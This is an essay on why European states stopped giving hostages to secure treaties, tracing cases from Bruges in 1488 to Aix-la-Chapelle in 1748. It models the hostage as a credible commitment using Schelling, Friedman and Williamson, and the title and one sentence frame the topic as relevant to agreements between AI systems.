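# Why European states stopped giving hostages to secure treaties, and what could replace hostages between AIs

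## What was a treaty hostage, and how was the guarantee meant to work?

A treaty hostage was a person whom one party to a treaty gave to the other to hold until the first had kept a promise. Ancient Egypt held high-ranking hostages from its vassal kingdoms, the Greeks and Romans used hostages too, and medieval rulers gave and received them to secure peace, debts and the possession of land. European states still wrote hostages into some of their treaties in the sixteenth century, but did so less and less often until they stopped in the middle of the eighteenth.

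Two parties may both stand to gain from an agreement and still fail to make it, because neither can rely on the other to keep it and no court can enforce it. Rulers used hostages to address this problem, and AI systems that make agreements with each other may face it too. From the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the rulers belonged to what historians call the European state system, a group of states that included France, Spain and England. These states dealt with each other continuously as sovereigns and accepted no common superior who could judge their quarrels.

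### Giving and taking

Until the end of the early modern period, a hostage was usually a person whom one side delivered to the other, more or less willingly, under an agreement, as Rebecca Valerius and Horst Carl point out in *Geiselstellung und Rechtssicherheit*, a study of hostages in two sixteenth-century peace treaties. Today the word suggests abduction and ransom. Hostage-taking differs from the older practice because it means seizing a person without the consent of that person's side, in order to force a concession. The hostage's own wishes might count for little under the older practice too, and a ruler who had just lost a war did not consent very freely. Even so, both sides had to recognise the person as security for a particular promise, which is not necessary when someone is simply held captive.

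*A haunting figure* (Herrmann and Palmieri, 2005), a history of hostages from antiquity onward, connects the two meanings with two rival derivations of the word. Some linguists trace it to the Latin *hospes*, a host or guest, and others to *obses*, a person kept in sight. The older sense survived for a while in written law. The Lieber Code, the rules of war that the Union army adopted in 1863, still described a hostage as a person "accepted as a pledge", but added that hostages had become rare.

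The category of hostage never had clear boundaries. *The State of Play* (Bennett and Weikert, 2016), a survey of research on medieval hostages, compares the practice with the fostering of sons, the betrothal of daughters and the wardship of heirs, all of which placed a member of one family in the hands of another. A prisoner could become a hostage, and vice versa. Armies also held people until an occupied or threatened territory paid the sum it had promised, and these people may be called contribution hostages.

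Over time, hostages came to secure narrower obligations. Valerius and Carl find that in many medieval treaties hostages guaranteed the whole agreement, while early modern treaties attached them to single clauses, such as the return of a province or the surrender of a fortress. Kampmann and Carl, in *Historische Sicherheitsforschung und die Sicherheit des Friedens*, likewise conclude that hostages protected particular treaties and did little for peace in general. Hostages are well suited to single clauses because everyone can see whether a garrison has left by the agreed day, and so knows when the hostage should go home.

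### The people and their treatment

A hostage first had to be of high rank. The negotiators' surviving letters show how hostages were chosen for the peace of Vervins, which France and Spain concluded in 1598. Spain had agreed to give back the French towns it held, including Calais, and King Henry IV of France wanted hostages until it had done so. He asked for two Spaniards and two Netherlanders, and at first named only one of them, the admiral of Aragon. On 8 May his envoys named the other three: the general of the Spanish artillery and the two leading nobles of the Spanish Netherlands, the duke of Aarschot and the count of Arenberg. Valerius and Carl observe that the return of a few towns hardly required all the highest military and social figures on the other side. The Spanish negotiators were taken aback by the names, but they never disputed Henry's right to ask for hostages.

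Aarschot did not want to go as a hostage. In 1583 he had helped lead the armed resistance to a French coup in the Netherlands, in which by his own account 1,500 Frenchmen died, and he feared that their relatives would kill him. The hostages were meant to guarantee the treaty, but they needed a guarantee of their own, so Aarschot's master, Archduke Albert, asked for Henry's royal word that they would be safe. Henry gave only an informal, courteous assurance that their welfare mattered to him.

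The treaty required France to treat the hostages according to their rank and to return them in good health, without delay, once Spain had met its obligations. They crossed the border on 6 June, dined among dignitaries at Amiens, and on 21 June watched Henry swear to the peace in Notre-Dame. Spain returned the towns quickly, so on 23 July Henry let all four hostages leave early on their word of honour. Aarschot also benefited from the stay, during which Henry raised his ancestral seat in Picardy to a duchy.

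Herrmann and Palmieri take this kind of life as typical. They say noble hostages lived much as they had at home, often with wide freedom of movement, as the British hostages of 1748 did in Paris. Their further claim that such hostages never really feared for their lives is too strong, because Aarschot plainly did. Bennett and Weikert list medieval hostages whom their keepers killed, starved or mutilated, including those disfigured by Cnut, the Danish king of England. Some stays also lasted much longer than six weeks. Jean d'Angoulême, a French count whom the Treaty of Buzançais delivered to the English in 1412, remained with them for thirty-three years. Hostages' release depended on the treaty's terms being carried out, so a treaty with no deadline set no limit on how long they could be held.

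Holding hostages also showed a ruler's power, whether or not he would ever harm them. King John of England displayed his Scottish hostages at a feast in 1213 to show his dominance over Scotland. At Vervins, only Spain gave hostages, which showed all of Europe that Spain had fared worse. A ruler might therefore ask for hostages without any serious plan for what to do if the promise was broken.

### Why a promise needed a person behind it

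Most treaties require one side to deliver before the other, and that side risks being cheated. At Vervins, France had to stop fighting and ratify the peace while Spanish troops still occupied French towns. The troops had a month to leave, and some of the garrisons were in mutiny over pay. If Spain had changed its mind in the third week, Henry would have signed the treaty without getting Calais back.

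The side that goes first needs a credible commitment from the other, meaning a promise that others can believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) with an example from company law. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, alongside the right to sue. Being open to lawsuits benefits a company because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise to keep quiet but has no way to make the promise believable. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose it if the prisoner talks.

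That act serves the same purpose as a hostage, and Schelling remarks in a footnote that people once exchanged hostages for such purposes. He also describes an alternative. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they split the sum into many small payments and take turns, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each payment gives the other person a reason to continue. The method works well for money, but a fortress is hard to hand over in parts, and early modern treaties tended to use hostages to secure fortresses.

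### The guarantee as an inequality

The reasoning fits in one line. Let G be what the giver of the hostage would gain by breaking the promise, H what the hostage is worth to the giver, and q the chance that the holder, after a breach, really makes the giver suffer that loss. Breaking the promise brings G and costs, on average, q times H. The giver therefore keeps the promise if

G < q × H.

When G = 100 and H = 300, the promise holds only if q is greater than 100/300, or one third. If the giver puts the chance of losing the hostage at one half, the expected loss from breach is 150, which exceeds the gain of 100, so the giver keeps the promise. At one quarter, the expected loss is 75, so the giver gains by breaking it. The giver decides based on their own estimate of q, so a holder who is privately determined to act after a breach but looks mild has a poor guarantee.

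The inequality explains the insistence on high-ranking hostages. A hostage worth 1,000 would secure the same promise with a q of only one tenth. But H and q are not independent, because the people a king values most are usually princes and great nobles, whom another king will be most reluctant to hurt.

The hostage's value to the holder also matters a good deal. The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, shows why with a sale of rice. A buyer orders a hundred bushels for delivery in a month, and the seller fears that the buyer will refuse them. The seller could demand a cash deposit, but cash is as useful to the seller as to the buyer, so the seller would have a reason to find a pretext, keep the money and sell the rice to somebody else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, the buyer has just as much to lose and the seller has nothing to gain by cheating.

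Oliver Williamson, who studied how firms make contracts that courts cannot easily enforce, gave the fullest economic treatment of hostages. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes commitments, which support exchange, from threats, which are used in rivalry, and uses the hostage as its model of a commitment. His later book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), develops this model through the example of a manufacturer who must buy special equipment for one customer, who may cancel.

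In a hypothetical example, the product will turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the customer, with each value equally likely. The equipment costs 10 and has no other use, and making the product costs another 20.

| | No hostage | Customer posts a hostage worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which the manufacturer breaks even | about 35.5 | 30 |
| Customer confirms the order if the product is worth more than | about 35.5 | 20 |
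| Customer's average gain | about 20.8 | 22 |

Without a hostage, the manufacturer has to recover the cost of its equipment from the orders that go through. This raises the price, and the customer then cancels some orders that were worth making. If the customer gives a hostage that the manufacturer keeps on cancellation, the price falls and every worthwhile order goes ahead. The party that gives the hostage therefore gains from it. A defeated king might not have readily seen it that way, but a ruler whom nobody believed could get no terms at all.

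In this model the ideal hostage is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, because the manufacturer needs compensation for the wasted equipment. Williamson then returns to the worry about deposits, that a holder who values the hostage may contrive a breach in order to keep it. He gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as security. The king does better to send the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Williamson limits this advice to cases where the hostage serves only to sort reliable partners from unreliable ones, since an unwanted hostage compensates nobody for a broken promise. A king's son was mostly this kind of hostage, because losing him would hurt his father but would not give the other side its fortress back.

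### Three ways to fail

In 1152, during the civil war between King Stephen of England and his cousin Matilda, Stephen besieged Newbury Castle, which a minor baron named John Marshal held for her. John asked for a truce, promised to surrender if no relief came, and gave his young son William as security. He then used the truce to bring in men and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who later became regent of England. The story comes from an admiring biography written soon after William's death, so the dialogue may be partly invented.

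In Friedman's reading, Stephen overestimated H, the boy's worth to his father. The mistake could just as easily have been about q. If the father was sure that Stephen would not hang a child, he could safely sound indifferent, which made the hanging look pointless. Both explanations fit the father's behaviour, and nobody can now tell which is right.

Schelling had pointed out that a threat exists to prevent an act, so once the act has happened, carrying out the threat serves no purpose and is merely unpleasant for everyone. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he added that a threat's credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Killing William would have troubled Stephen and gained him nothing at Newbury. But Friedman notes that it might have helped him elsewhere, because fewer men would have defied him as John Marshal did if he were known for carrying out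 such threats.

One study note on Williamson's article turns this into an objection to the whole theory. If the holder has a reason to carry out the loss when the moment comes, he will; if he has none, he won't; and talk of hostages adds nothing. The objection is right that everything depends on q, but it doesn't account for how much q varies with the kind of loss. Killing a hostage does the holder much more harm than refusing to send him home. Suppose the giver sees a one-in-four chance of an execution, which would be a loss of 300 to him, so his expected loss is 75. Suppose he is also certain that a breach would lead to indefinite detention, a loss of 120. If he would gain 100 from the breach, the threat of detention deters him and the threat of execution does not. Most treaty hostages, to the extent that they worked, probably worked through the threat of detention. Carl, in *Intervention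 und Geiselstellung*, describes the hostage as a lasting means of pressure on a ruler who has gone free.

The guarantee can also fail when the holder is willing to act, because the giver wants the breach more than the hostage. In Friedman's example, from Norse myth, the gods want to bind the wolf Fenrir. He will let them try a fetter on him only if one of them, Tyr, puts his right hand in the wolf's jaws as a pledge that they will release him. The wolf loses nothing by biting, so q is effectively 1. The gods leave him bound, and Tyr loses the hand. With the numbers above, the guarantee fails this way whenever G exceeds 300, however resolute the holder is.

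Real breaches tend to mix the two causes. Francis I of France, whom the emperor Charles V had captured in battle, gained his freedom in 1526 by promising to cede Burgundy and sending his two eldest sons to Spain in his place. He then kept Burgundy, which was a very large G. Valerius and Carl argue that the French court had also judged q to be close to zero, at least for the death of both boys. The regent would hardly have agreed to send them if anyone had thought that possible, because the risk to the dynasty would have been unbearable. Valerius and Carl know of no documented case in early modern Europe in which a holder killed a hostage for a breach of treaty. Harsher treatment of the princes was possible, but it made the Spaniards look as dishonourable as the king who had cheated them.

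The guarantee could also fail if the holder kept the hostage even though the giver had performed, or was ready to. After the Treaty of Norham in 1209, the Scottish princesses Margaret and Isabella went to England, where they were to marry sons of King John. Weikert (2016) recounts in *The Princesses Who Might have been Hostages* that neither had married by 1215, when Magna Carta mentioned them, and that in 1220 their brother, King Alexander, was still demanding the promised marriages. It is uncertain whether they were hostages. The chronicler Matthew Paris called them hostages, the annals of Dunstable did not, and Weikert notes a long argument over whether they were honoured guests. The difference may have mattered little to their family, since John held two valuable people and had no pressing reason to part with them.

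This possibility changes the inequality. Let s be the chance that the holder keeps the hostage even though the giver has performed. Keeping the promise now costs s times H on average, so the giver keeps it only if

G < (q − s) × H.

With G = 100, H = 300 and s = 0.1, q must exceed 0.43 instead of 0.33. If the holder is as likely to keep the hostage after performance as after breach, the right-hand side is zero and the hostage secures nothing, however valuable. The giver must therefore believe both that the holder will act if the promise is broken and that the holder will release the hostage if it is kept. Schelling, who likened the modern strategy of terror to the ancient institution of hostages, made the same point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it implies a promise to spare him when he complies.

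### A clause that announced distrust

Asking for a hostage also signalled that the treaty might not hold. The French jurist Jean Bodin, writing in the late sixteenth century, reported a common view that honest princes needed no security beyond mutual trust, and that hostages were for cases where good faith was in doubt or the other party was an enemy. A joint research project by historians at Marburg and Giessen has built on this idea. Its description, the University of Marburg's *Hostages in the Early Modern Period*, holds that a hostage was meant to secure a treaty but also communicated that somebody might break it.

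Valerius and Carl also see some trust in giving hostages. A father who sends his children to an enemy relies on that enemy's honour, and Francis relied on it heavily. But a treaty needs a different kind of trust. Because Francis trusted Charles not to hurt the two boys, he found it easier to break his word.

The people involved felt that the word "hostage" was a slight. When the Brussels government empowered its four noblemen to receive Henry IV's oath in 1598, the drafters of the document carefully avoided the word *otages*. Aarschot avoided it too, recalling in his memoirs that he went to Paris as "premier député", the first of the delegates.

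## When did hostages disappear from European treaties, and where did they last?

By the time Aarschot went to Paris in 1598, European rulers seldom asked each other for hostages. Valerius and Carl (in Carl, Babel and Kampmann, *Sicherheitsprobleme im 16. und 17. Jahrhundert*, 2019) place Vervins among the last important European peace treaties to require them. Hostages disappeared from such treaties after the peace of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1748. They lasted longer in wartime agreements and in treaties that governments of European origin made with Native American and African peoples.

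This chronology comes from individual cases. Valerius and Carl give no figures for how many treaties in each century had a hostage clause, so their work can't show how steep the decline was or when it was fastest. Even a full count would leave gaps, because most late medieval peace treaties do not name the hostages and historians cannot always tell who went.

| Agreement | Hostages | Promise they secured | What happened |
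|---|---|---|---|
| Bruges, 1488 | Three nobles on Maximilian of Habsburg's side | Maximilian's concessions to the Flemish | Maximilian broke it within days |
| Madrid, 1526 | Two sons of Francis I of France | Return of Burgundy to Charles V | Francis broke it; Charles kept the boys until 1530 |
| Cateau-Cambrésis, 1559 (France and Spain) | Hostages from both sides | Exchange of territory | Both sides carried out the exchange |
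| Cateau-Cambrésis, 1559 (France and England) | French nobles | Return of Calais after eight years, or 500,000 crowns | England settled for 120,000 crowns in 1564 |
| France and John Casimir, 1576 | Six men | Payment of a large sum | Two of the six refused to go |
| Vervins, 1598 | Two Spaniards and two Netherlanders | Return of French towns | Spain kept it |
| Pleidelsheim, 1693 | Leading men of Württemberg | Payment of a war contribution | Württemberg paid; France held the men for over three years |
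| Aix-la-Chapelle, 1748 | Two British peers | Return of Cape Breton to France | Britain kept it |
| Fort Stanwix, 1784 | Six members of the Six Nations | Return of prisoners | Unclear |
| Fort McIntosh, 1785 | Three Wyandot and Delaware chiefs | Return of prisoners | Unclear |
| Upper Casamance, 1861 | Four sons of local leaders | Peace with France | Unclear |

### Two captive rulers

The captured rulers at Bruges and Madrid each gained their freedom by agreeing to a treaty and leaving hostages behind. Medieval kings had made the same bargain. Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012) traces it from Baldwin II of Jerusalem in 1123 to James I of Scotland in 1424.

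The captive of 1488 was Maximilian of Habsburg, the elected German king and son of the emperor Frederick III. He governed the Netherlands for his young son, who had inherited them from his mother, but the great Flemish towns disputed Maximilian's right to govern. In February, the citizens of Bruges clashed with his German soldiers, then shut the town gates and locked him up. They tortured and executed two of his councillors within sight of his prison.

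The Flemish soon came under heavy pressure to release Maximilian. The pope threatened to excommunicate them, and the emperor marched towards Flanders with 10,000 to 15,000 men. According to Carl, Maximilian's side seems to have proposed hostages late in April to get him out. The idea was familiar to both sides. Nobles knew a vassal's personal duty to his lord, and courts in the Netherlands could order a person who stood surety for a debt into detention.

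On 12 May Maximilian signed the treaty, giving up the regency in Flanders and promising to dismiss his foreign officials and withdraw his mercenaries from the Netherlands. The first article dealt with the hostages, and finding them had nearly wrecked the negotiations. Maximilian had named two German princes, but they refused to go, and he had to offer two lesser nobles instead. The third hostage, whom both sides cared about most, was Philip of Cleves, a relative of the old dukes of Burgundy and Maximilian's commander in Flanders. Philip agreed, changed his mind when the princes refused, and agreed again only on the eve of the ceremony. He had recently seized Sluis, the port of Bruges, and had reason to fear that the citizens of Bruges would arrest him to get it back. When Philip went to Bruges, his father therefore stayed in Sluis as a counter-pledge, or what Carl calls a second-order hostage.

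The city of Ghent, which was to hold Philip, distrusted Maximilian and also insisted that he release Philip from all his oaths of loyalty for as long as Philip was a hostage. On 16 May Maximilian swore to the treaty in the market square of Bruges, on the cross, the Gospels and the relics of a local saint. Philip swore to stay in Ghent until Maximilian had fulfilled every clause. He also swore, though the treaty did not require it, to help the Flemish estates, the assembly that represented the county, against anyone who broke the peace. When the party had passed the town gate and Maximilian was free, Philip asked him to confirm his promise again. Maximilian did so, which made it harder for him to claim later that he had promised only under duress.

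On 24 May, eight days after swearing the oath, Maximilian met his father, the emperor, at Leuven, where a council of princes declared the oath void because rebels had forced it from him. The imperial army then moved on Ghent. Bruges released its two German hostages when the emperor demanded them, but Philip took command of the defence of Flanders. On 9 June he wrote to Maximilian and the emperor that his oath as a hostage obliged him to fight them. Maximilian replied that Philip owed obedience to the emperor, and that no later oath could override that duty. Philip answered that he had sworn to God, who ranked above the emperor.

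Philip captured Brussels and held out until 1492, when he made peace and recovered his offices and his father's property. Maximilian accused him of having planned it all to gain power in Flanders. Some modern historians also suspect a plan, since the proposal to send Philip to Ghent seems to have come from a conversation between him and his father. Whatever Philip intended, Maximilian lost his hostage through the breach in a way that the simple model of the guarantee leaves out. The Flemish did not need to harm Philip or keep him locked up, because he joined them. This was a heavier loss than detention, but it could deter Maximilian only if he foresaw it, and even then he may have judged that control of Flanders was worth more than one commander.

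Francis I, whom imperial troops captured at Pavia in February 1525, followed much the same course. He at first refused to cede Burgundy, then agreed on condition that he could go home to win the consent of the French authorities. The Treaty of Madrid let his mother, Louise of Savoy, who was governing France, choose whether to send the king's two eldest sons as hostages or the heir to the throne with twelve named nobles. The two boys went, though Valerius and Carl note that it is uncertain how this was decided. France may have kept its leading nobles because it would have needed them if the war resumed. On 17 March 1526 the two sides exchanged Francis for his sons in the middle of the Bidasoa, the river on the border, following a procedure they had negotiated in detail.

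Before Francis signed the treaty, he had secretly declared, in writing and before witnesses, that he would not keep it because he was acting under duress. An assembly of the Burgundian estates later supported him, much as the princes at Leuven had supported Maximilian. Holding the boys hostage did not make Francis keep the treaty. Charles V released them in 1530, after a new peace under which Francis kept Burgundy and paid a ransom of two million crowns.

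### Towns and debts, 1559 to 1598

Hostages had a better record when they secured smaller promises that were due soon. At Cateau-Cambrésis in 1559, France and Spain each had territory to hand over. Both gave hostages, and the treaty set out how the transfers would be coordinated, so neither side had to make all its concessions first and trust the other to follow.

France's separate treaty with England at Cateau-Cambrésis contained a promise that ran for much longer. The French had captured Calais, the last English possession on the continent, in January 1558. They would hold the town for eight years, then either return it or pay 500,000 crowns. French noblemen went to England as security. In 1562, during the first French war of religion, English troops occupied Le Havre, and the French argued that Queen Elizabeth had broken the peace and lost her claim to Calais. At Troyes in 1564 she accepted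 120,000 crowns and released the hostages, and Calais stayed French.

The length of the term was much of the problem. A month for a garrison to leave allows little time for a new quarrel, but eight years gave both governments time to fall out over something else. France could then claim that England had broken the treaty, and holding a few noblemen did not help Elizabeth settle that dispute.

The French crown gave hostages again in 1576, as security for the large sums demanded by John Casimir, a prince of the Palatinate who had brought an army into the French wars. Six men gathered at Nancy for the handover, but two then refused to go. Valerius and Carl describe the episode as rather chaotic. One of the hostages was Pomponne de Bellièvre, who negotiated the peace of Vervins for Henry IV in 1598.

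By then Bellièvre's experience was unusual. Henry's instructions of 28 January 1598 told his envoys to demand hostages, with the treaty of 1559 as the precedent. The negotiators from the Spanish Netherlands did not know exactly what the hostages would have to do, so they sent one of their own, Verreycken, back to Brussels to look up the procedure in the chancery archive.

They needed to know because Henry wanted more from the hostages than security for the towns. His envoys justified demanding such prominent men by saying that the hostages would also witness the ratification and receive the king's oath to the peace. Once across the border, the four nobles acted largely as an official delegation. Valerius and Carl conclude that a peace treaty no longer needed hostages to be binding. Any delegation of suitable rank could have received the oath.

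Spain did return the towns, but the hostages may have had little to do with it. The Spanish crown had gone bankrupt again and was also fighting England and the Dutch. Philip II wanted to end the war with France and leave the southern Netherlands to his daughter and her future husband, Archduke Albert. Even without four noble hostages in Paris, he had little to gain and much to lose by keeping a few French towns.

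### Württemberg, 1693 to 1696

After Vervins, hostages became increasingly a tool of armies, which took them as security for contributions, the sums that territories paid to avoid destruction. The University of Marburg's project description *Securitisation by Holding Hostages in the Early Modern Period* distinguishes these hostages from people whom small raiding parties seized for ransom. Unlike those captives, contribution hostages represented a whole city or territory that had agreed by contract to pay.

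The best-studied case comes from the Nine Years' War, which Louis XIV of France began in 1688 and soon fought against most of western Europe. Beckmann's *D' Franzosa kommet!* describes how a French marshal had demand forms printed in advance and sent riders to deliver them to towns in the duchy of Württemberg. Almost all the towns paid, because they knew what French troops had done in the neighbouring Palatinate. On the other side, a manual by the imperial general Montecuccoli similarly advised commanders to carry off an enemy's leading people as hostages and pretend this was an honour.

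In 1692 the French captured Friedrich Karl, who was ruling Württemberg for his under-age nephew. According to Fritz's *Südwestdeutschland und das Franzosenjahr 1693*, Louis received him in Paris with full honours and hoped to persuade him to leave the alliance against France. Before Friedrich Karl had decided, the emperor declared the nephew, who was not yet seventeen, to be of age. This ended Friedrich Karl's rule, so the French gained little from capturing him. A captive ruler's value depends on his office, which his allies may be able to give to somebody else.

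The next summer a French army of about 80,000 men advanced to the Neckar, the river that runs through the duchy. In a treaty at Pleidelsheim, Württemberg promised to pay an enormous contribution, and France promised not to lay the country waste. Württemberg also provided hostages, whom the French took to Strasbourg.

French troops then burned Marbach, Backnang, Winnenden and several other towns. Beckmann sees this as a deliberate scorched-earth policy to deny the imperial army food and shelter. Fritz disagrees, because he finds no order for destruction in 1693 and the French commander had offered the towns guards against his own soldiers. In the villages where the army had its headquarters, the French seem not to have killed a single inhabitant. The violence occurred 10 to 20 kilometres away, where foraging parties were out of their officers' control and attacks on French guards invited reprisals.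 This pattern supports Fritz's explanation, since a policy of destruction would hardly have spared the places nearest the army. Under either explanation, the people of Württemberg had promised to pay for protection and had not received it.

The duchy still had to pay. The two governments disagreed over what certain articles of the treaty meant, and France held the hostages for more than three years. Beckmann puts the price of their release at 1.2 million gulden, which the duchy had to raise through special taxes. The ducal government estimated its other losses from the invasion at over two million.

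Berndt (2023), in *For the rescue of the poor fatherland*, argues that the hostages were nevertheless a reliable security for France because of who they were. Some represented the estates, the assembly that spoke for the duchy against its ruler, and others were senior officials. All belonged to the *Ehrbarkeit*, the non-noble elite, which had access to much of Württemberg's money. The hostages also knew the people who could raise the contribution.

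The hostages used those connections, writing home to argue for the payment, which many people in Württemberg resisted because they feared its economic and legal consequences. The hostages said they had saved the country from destruction by their own sacrifice, and that it now had a duty to save them. They also argued that their continued detention endangered the common good, because they represented Württemberg, and that leaving them in prison would disgrace the duchy and particular people in it.

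The hostages' appeals to "the fatherland" had particular force because the estates and the duke were disputing who had authority to act for the country, and the estates used the same language to support their claim. If the estates failed to free men who had suffered for Württemberg, they could hardly go on saying that they stood for it. Berndt leaves open whether the hostages intended to put this pressure on the estates, but concludes that the dispute within the duchy helped France.

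The sons of Francis I mattered far more to their father than any official did to the duke of Württemberg, but they were children and could do nothing to bring about the transfer of Burgundy. The Württemberg hostages, by contrast, could help bring about what they were held to secure. France also had no need to threaten their lives. It only had to wait, because every month in Strasbourg was a further burden on them and their families.

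The detention also shows how a dispute over a treaty's terms can give the holder a pretext for keeping the hostages longer. The leading families of Württemberg had little choice but to accept this, because the men held in Strasbourg came from those families.

### Treaties outside Europe

Kampmann and Carl write that hostages were used alongside other securities in colonial and military settings. The early treaties between the United States and Native nations are clear examples. In October 1784, American commissioners made peace with the Six Nations of the Iroquois confederacy at Fort Stanwix, New York. The first article required the Six Nations to deliver six hostages immediately. The United States would keep them until four of the nations, the Seneca, Mohawk, Onondaga and Cayuga, had given up all the prisoners they had taken in the war of independence.

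The treaty of Fort McIntosh, in Pennsylvania, followed in January 1785 and also began by requiring hostages. One Wyandot and two Delaware chiefs had to stay with the commissioners until their side returned the prisoners it held. As late as 1795, the treaty of Greenville, which ended another war in the Ohio country, required ten chiefs to remain as hostages for the same purpose.

These clauses closely resemble the terms of Vervins, but the obligation was harder to check. The Americans had no complete list of the captives living in Native towns, and some captives might not have wished to return. An official who wanted to keep the hostages longer could say that somebody was still missing. The treaty texts do not show how often this happened.

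France accepted hostages in West Africa even later, in 1861, when the leaders of upper Casamance, in what is now southern Senegal, handed over four of their sons as surety for a peace treaty. Herrmann and Palmieri, who report the case, do not say what happened to the boys or whether the peace lasted. They say that the few hostages given by agreement after the end of the eighteenth century all belong to colonial history. France still took hostages from African leaders more than a century after Aix-la-Chapelle, so it had not given up the practice on principle.

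The American jurist Francis Lieber wrote in his code of 1863 that hostages were rare. His definition covered hostages given for any agreement that enemies make during a war or as a result of one, which would include a contribution like Württemberg's as well as a peace treaty. The code did not forbid the practice, but it required officers to treat a hostage like a prisoner of war, according to rank. Lieber's remark is one well-informed lawyer's impression, and he gave no figures, but it suggests that by the 1860s even armies in the field made little use of hostages given by agreement.

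### Why 1748 is only "among the last"

The usual end date applies only to peace treaties between European states. Valerius and Carl rely for that date on Kosto and on a legal history that Ascan Lutteroth published in 1922. Neither they nor anyone they cite claims to have searched every European treaty after 1748, so a minor agreement with a hostage clause could still turn up.

By the late eighteenth century, nations no longer gave hostages for treaties with each other, according to the Prussian jurist Carl Gottlieb Svarez. He said this in lectures on law and the state to the crown prince, who might have to negotiate such terms himself as king. Svarez still listed hostages among the securities for a treaty and explained how they worked, using the Treaty of Madrid as an example, but he added that one was more likely to meet them in war.

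The word "hostage" outlived the practice of giving hostages, which caused some confusion about when the practice ended. In 1799 the French Republic passed a "law of hostages", which the University of Marburg project also studies. It allowed the authorities to seize relatives of émigrés and nobles in rebellious districts and hold them responsible for attacks there. Nobody had offered these people as security for a promise, so the law is an example of hostage-taking rather than of giving hostages to secure a treaty.

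## What happened to the British hostages of 1748?

On 18 October 1748 negotiators at Aix-la-Chapelle signed the peace that ended the War of the Austrian Succession, in which Britain, Austria and the Dutch Republic had fought France and Spain. France had conquered much of the Low Countries and taken Madras, the main British trading post in south-east India. Britain held Louisbourg, the French fortress on Cape Breton Island, off Nova Scotia. Each side agreed to give back its conquests, but only Britain had to give hostages, who would be held until it had done so.

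### The article and the secret article

Article IX of the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle* required George II to send Louis XV "two persons of rank and consideration" as soon as the parties had exchanged ratifications. The two would stay in France as hostages until reliable news arrived that Britain had returned Cape Breton and any other conquests in the East and West Indies. The treaty was in French, so English translations of the phrase differ. It often appears as "rank and distinction", and British ministers wrote "rank and condition".

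The ministers' letters, which Russell published in *Correspondence of John, Fourth Duke of Bedford* in 1842, show that a French draft had asked for peers of Great Britain as hostages. Bedford, the secretary of state who dealt with France, met his colleagues in London on 22 September to discuss it. (London dates ran eleven days behind those on the continent.) They hoped that France would settle for "persons of rank and condition". If it would not, they suggested putting that phrase in the treaty and promising privately that the two hostages would be peers. A few days later Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor and the country's senior judge, advised signing on condition that the treaty did not describe the hostages as peers.

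The published treaty left the word out, but there was also a separate and secret article. The catalogue record *Separate and Secret Article of the Definitive Treaty concluded at Aix-la-Chapelle*, at the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, describes it as "relating to British hostages". None of the ministers quoted the article in their letters that autumn, but they almost certainly understood it to require peers. On 14 October Bedford regretted that France had not been satisfied with the article in the main treaty, and immediately suggested what kind of peer to send. The letters do not show whether the secret article set any other conditions.

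Bedford told the Earl of Sandwich, who had led the negotiations, that nothing else in the treaty disturbed him, but that submitting to this was "undoubtedly mortifying". The government then tried to persuade France to set the secret article aside. By 6 November Hardwicke feared the attempt was failing, and said he had always suspected that the French would be too proud to give up the article once they had it.

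### Distance, delay and a weak hand

Article IX gives distance as the reason for the hostages. In the preliminary peace of April, the parties had agreed to make all their returns at the same time. They could do this in Europe, but orders took months to reach America and India, so the negotiators thought it impossible to fix a date for the returns there.

| Who had to give it back | What | When | Security |
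|---|---|---|---|
| France | Conquests in the Low Countries, including Maastricht and Bergen-op-Zoom | Within six weeks of ratification | None |
| France and Spain | Savoy and Nice | Within six weeks of ratification | Orders to the generals, in exchange for deeds giving up Parma and Piacenza |
| Britain | Cape Breton, with its guns and stores | No date | Two hostages and copies of the orders |
| France | Madras | No date | Copies of the orders |

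Ratifications were due within a month of the signing, so under the treaty's timetable France would leave the Low Countries by about the end of 1748. But France did not declare itself satisfied about Cape Breton until the end of August 1749. For about eight months, it would have been without its most valuable conquests while Britain still held Louisbourg. France had good reason to want some security, as is common when one side must carry out its part of an agreement first.

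France could have asked to keep a few Flemish towns until the news came from Cape Breton. Bedford suggested something similar for Savoy and Nice, in case the king of Sardinia was slow to join the peace. But the Low Countries belonged to Britain's allies, and Bedford worried that the French troops would be hard to move once they had settled into winter quarters. Sending two hostages to Paris allowed the French to leave sooner, so Britain's side also gained from the clause.

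Distance doesn't explain why France gave no hostages for Madras, which was even further away than Louisbourg. Perhaps the two places partly secured each other, since France could hold on to Madras if Britain kept Louisbourg. The hostages would then have covered only the remaining imbalance from France's early withdrawal in Europe. This is a reasonable defence of the clause, but the British ministers did not accept it. At their September meeting they thought it "highly reasonable" that France should give hostages too.

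They dropped the demand because they were sure France would never agree and did not want to delay the peace. Henry Pelham, who headed the government, thought the country was "undone" unless it cut its spending soon. Austria had just arranged with France, without telling the British, that each would withdraw 30,000 men from the Low Countries. Hardwicke thought continuing the war was impracticable. Legg (1934), in *British Diplomatic Instructions 1689-1789*, describes the peace as the consequence of a British defeat. Distance therefore explains why France wanted hostages, but Britain got none in return because it was in a weak position.

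### The anger at home

The terms were unpopular even apart from the hostages, because Britain was returning Louisbourg to France so that France would leave Flanders. New England colonists had dragged cannon through knee-deep marsh to capture Louisbourg in 1745. According to *The Two Sieges of Louisbourg* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2021), disease then killed perhaps a thousand of them while they held it through the winter, about ten times as many as had died in the fighting.

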